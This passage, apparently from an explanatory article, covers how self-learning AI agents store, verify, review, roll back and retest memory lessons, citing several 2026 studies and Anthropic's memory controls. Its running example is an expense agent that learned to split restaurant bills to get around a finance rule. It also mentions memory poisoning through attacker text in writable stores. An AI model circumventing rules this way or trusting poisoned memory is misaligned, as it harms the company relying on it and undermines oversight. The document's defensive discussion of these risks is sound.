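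Across 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark, agents averaged 54.1 points without memory, 55.5 with everything they had stored and 66.9 with Pham and colleagues' method. Most of that gain came from building three memory stores and using whichever did best on the practice tasks, or none if that did better. This step alone raised the average to 66.4. Removing harmful blocks from the stores mattered more when the stores were long.

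Neither method would stop the bill-splitting lesson unless somebody had put the limit into the scoring.

### Keeping the verdict with the lesson

Many systems check a lesson once and then treat it like every other entry. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the result of the check attached to the lesson for as long as the lesson is stored. A model grades each trajectory from 1 to 5 on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports that, whether its actions worked, and whether the experience would apply elsewhere. The system converts these grades into a reward between 0 and 1. A lesson becomes active only if its reward is at least 0.70 and its confidence is at least 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects it, keeps it as provisional or stores it as a warning.

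The system stores each entry's reward, confidence, label and time of checking. Later searches rank doubtful or outdated entries lower, and these details help the system choose between conflicting entries. Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with a filter that used the same kind of check only once. The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks completed, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | One-time filter | MemGuard |
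|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.8 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 44.2 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 69.1 |

With three of the four models, the filter provided most of the gain, and keeping the verdict added 1.1 to 1.6 points. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, keeping the verdict added 6.4 points.

The grading model also makes mistakes. The researchers inspected 800 grading decisions and agreed with 86% of those by one model and 83% of those by another. They then followed 60 wrongly accepted cases through the system. Later checks blocked 38, and the other 22 became active lessons. None of the four grades covers permission, so a split restaurant bill could score well on all of them. Wang and colleagues call for human review and a way to undo changes where the risks are high.

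### Checking against rules the agent can't change

In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026), breaking a limit counts as a failure. The agent does chores in a simulated home where hazards come up along the way. It may have to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be dusty, for example. The method, which the researchers call a Test-Verify-Write loop, works as follows:

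1. **Test.** The agent does the chore while a vision model records the relevant objects and their condition after every action.
2. **Verify.** A program compares this record with a set of safety rules. Some hazards have to be gone before a particular action, such as the dust before the apple touches the plate. Others, such as a running tap, have to be gone before the chore ends.
3. **Write.** The system stores successes and failures separately, and the agent's model uses both to revise its advice on dealing with that hazard.

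The agent can revise its advice but not the rules. GPT-4o translated 20 general safety principles into rules that a program can check, and people spent about an hour auditing them. The rules cover roughly 80% of the benchmark's 388 risks, which leaves almost 80 that the program can't detect. The program also depends on the vision model's record, so it will find nothing wrong if that model misses the dust.

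To measure progress, Sima and colleagues froze the memory after every 20 chores and tested the agent on the same 90 other chores. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the share that the agent completed safely rose from 20.0% to 42.2% after 60 chores. The share it completed, safely or not, rose from 60.0% to 64.4%, so the agent had not become safer by giving up on more chores. Some of the improvement was in timing, as the first version of the advice could lead the agent to turn off a tap before the cup was full.

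The finance department could take the same approach by adding a rule that no receipt may appear in more than one claim. A program that compares receipt numbers would then flag a split bill even though the form accepted both halves.

### Human review of lessons

A human reviewer can notice a breach of a limit that nobody has turned into a rule. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory software, lets developers require a reviewer's approval before an agent adds, deletes or merges stored entries. The software shows the reviewer how the proposed entry differs from the current one, and saves the change only if the reviewer accepts it. By default, entries can expire without approval, so a restriction with an end date could disappear without anyone looking at it.

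A lesson can seem reasonable to a reviewer and still be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that had to collect long lists from a service that returned them in pages. The agent had learned from many episodes to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. It assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had solved without the lesson. After a person reworded the lesson to set the page size explicitly and continue until a page came back empty, the score on the harder tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0.

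Someone who saw only the original sentence would probably have approved it, because the mistake was in a default setting that the sentence didn't mention. The number of episodes the sentence was based on would have made it look even safer. Reviewers therefore need to see the cases a lesson came from, such as the twelve taxi fares.

Reviewing every lesson may take too long. If an agent writes 30 lessons a day and each takes 3 minutes to review, the reviews take an hour and a half a day. A company could have people review only the lessons that involve payments, affect access to data or loosen an existing rule. The agent shouldn't choose those lessons itself, since it may not have recognized that splitting a bill gets around a rule.

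### Who can write, and where a lesson came from

Review is easier when fewer parts of the system can change the store. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), the agent that does the tasks can only read the store. A separate curator agent reviews the evidence after each task, and only it can create, change or delete entries. It finishes before the next task begins, so no half-finished change can affect that task. Memory poisoning is still possible, because the curator reads what the first agent encountered, which may include misleading text from a website.

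Anthropic documents similar controls for its hosted agents. A session can use up to eight memory stores, each either read-only or writable. The file system enforces the read-only setting, so the agent can't get around it by ignoring an instruction. But stores are writable by default, and Anthropic warns that an attacker's text could get into a writable store and later sessions would trust it.

The finance department could put its rules in a read-only store and let the expense agent keep its notes in a writable one. The agent then couldn't delete the guest rule. It could still write a note that contradicts the rule, so its instructions would have to give finance's store priority.

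Provenance is the record of where a lesson came from. Anthropic's system saves an unchangeable version of a memory after every edit, and it links the agent's own edits to the session in which it made them. This narrows the search for the source of a bad lesson, but a session may include dozens of emails and web pages, so the lesson itself should include its source, such as "twelve taxi claims, 8 to 19 euros".

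### Undoing a lesson

Anthropic has no restore button, so a developer restores an old version of a memory by retrieving it and writing its text back as a new version. Versions survive even if someone deletes the memory they belong to. The system keeps them for 30 days, except for the most recent ones, which it always keeps. A company that wants a longer history has to export it.

Developers can also remove the text of an old version, such as one that contains a password, while keeping the record of who changed it and when.

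Restoring one note doesn't undo what followed from it. Suppose the expense agent wrote the taxi lesson on 3 March, and by June five later notes rely on it. A full repair would have four steps:

1. Find the session that wrote the lesson and the cases behind it.
2. Use the session logs, which in Anthropic's system show when the agent read or wrote a file, to find later sessions that opened the lesson. Then check the notes they wrote.
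3. Restore or correct all the affected notes.
4. Go through the claims the agent filed in those sessions, because restoring a file doesn't return money that finance has already paid.

Restoring a copy of the whole store from 2 March would be quicker, but it would also delete every good lesson added since then. It is a sensible emergency measure while someone works through the list. Consolidation is easier to reverse, since Anthropic's version writes its result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged.

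### Why approval lapses

If the finance department tests and approves the expense agent in September, the approval applies to the model together with the lessons stored at that time. Each new lesson changes the store, so by December the same model may treat the same receipt differently.

Approving the learning method doesn't solve this problem. Pham and colleagues ran one method three times with the same model and training tasks, but with the tasks in a different order each time. On AppWorld, the three resulting agents scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, while the agent without memory scored 78.4. Two departments could install the same approved agent and, a few months later, have agents that perform very differently.

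A company could instead approve a model and a store of lessons as a fixed pair. The agent would work from the approved store while new lessons went into a second one. After testing the second store, the company would switch to it and keep the old one in case of trouble. New lessons would take effect late, so the expense agent might go on filing dinners without names for weeks. To reduce the delay, the company could let the agent use a new lesson within the current task, as StepLearn does, and let an authorized person add an urgent rule directly.

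### Repeating a fixed set of tests

The simplest way to test each new store is to rerun the same tasks and safety questions. The scores are comparable because the tests haven't become easier or harder. The problems that a fixed set can reveal depend on which tasks and questions it includes.

| Change in the agent | Would a fixed set of tests reveal it? |
|---|---|
| It refuses far fewer harmful requests | Yes, if the set includes such requests |
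| It can no longer do an old kind of task | Yes, if the set includes that kind |
| It breaks a rule in 1 of 50 relevant cases | 87% likely with 100 relevant tests |
| It splits large restaurant bills | Only if a test includes a large bill without guest names |
| It acts on a false lesson about one supplier | Only if a test involves that supplier |
| It follows a rule that finance has since changed | No, because the expected answer is out of date too |

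The 87% is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, which is correct only if the tests are independent. More tests of the same kind don't help with the false lesson about the supplier, because the agent retrieves it only for similar tasks. Each important new lesson therefore needs a few tests of its own, on cases just inside and just outside its condition. For the taxi lesson, those might be fares of 19, 21 and 140 euros.

When a rule changes, an agent that has correctly learned the new rule will fail a test written for the old one. Someone has to update the test's expected answers, or the company may undo a good lesson.

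Very small test sets give little protection. One method that Zhao and colleagues compared with StepLearn retrains the model's weights and uses nine fixed tasks to decide whether to keep each update. It kept all 20 updates. An update that ruined a random 10% of the agent's abilities would leave all nine tasks unaffected 39% of the time.

The agent must not learn from the tests. Attaching its store as read-only during testing prevents this, and the results still reflect everything it has learned so far. Developers can also overfit to the tests. If they try ten versions of a store and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, so they should hold back some tests for the final decision.

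How often an agent needs testing depends more on how fast its store of lessons changes than on the time since the last test. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues tested became unsafe within ten rounds, and an agent that writes 30 lessons a day could change that much between two monthly tests. A company could run a short set of tests after every 20 new lessons and the full set before it switches to a new store. It could also test right after any change to a lesson about money, access or permission.
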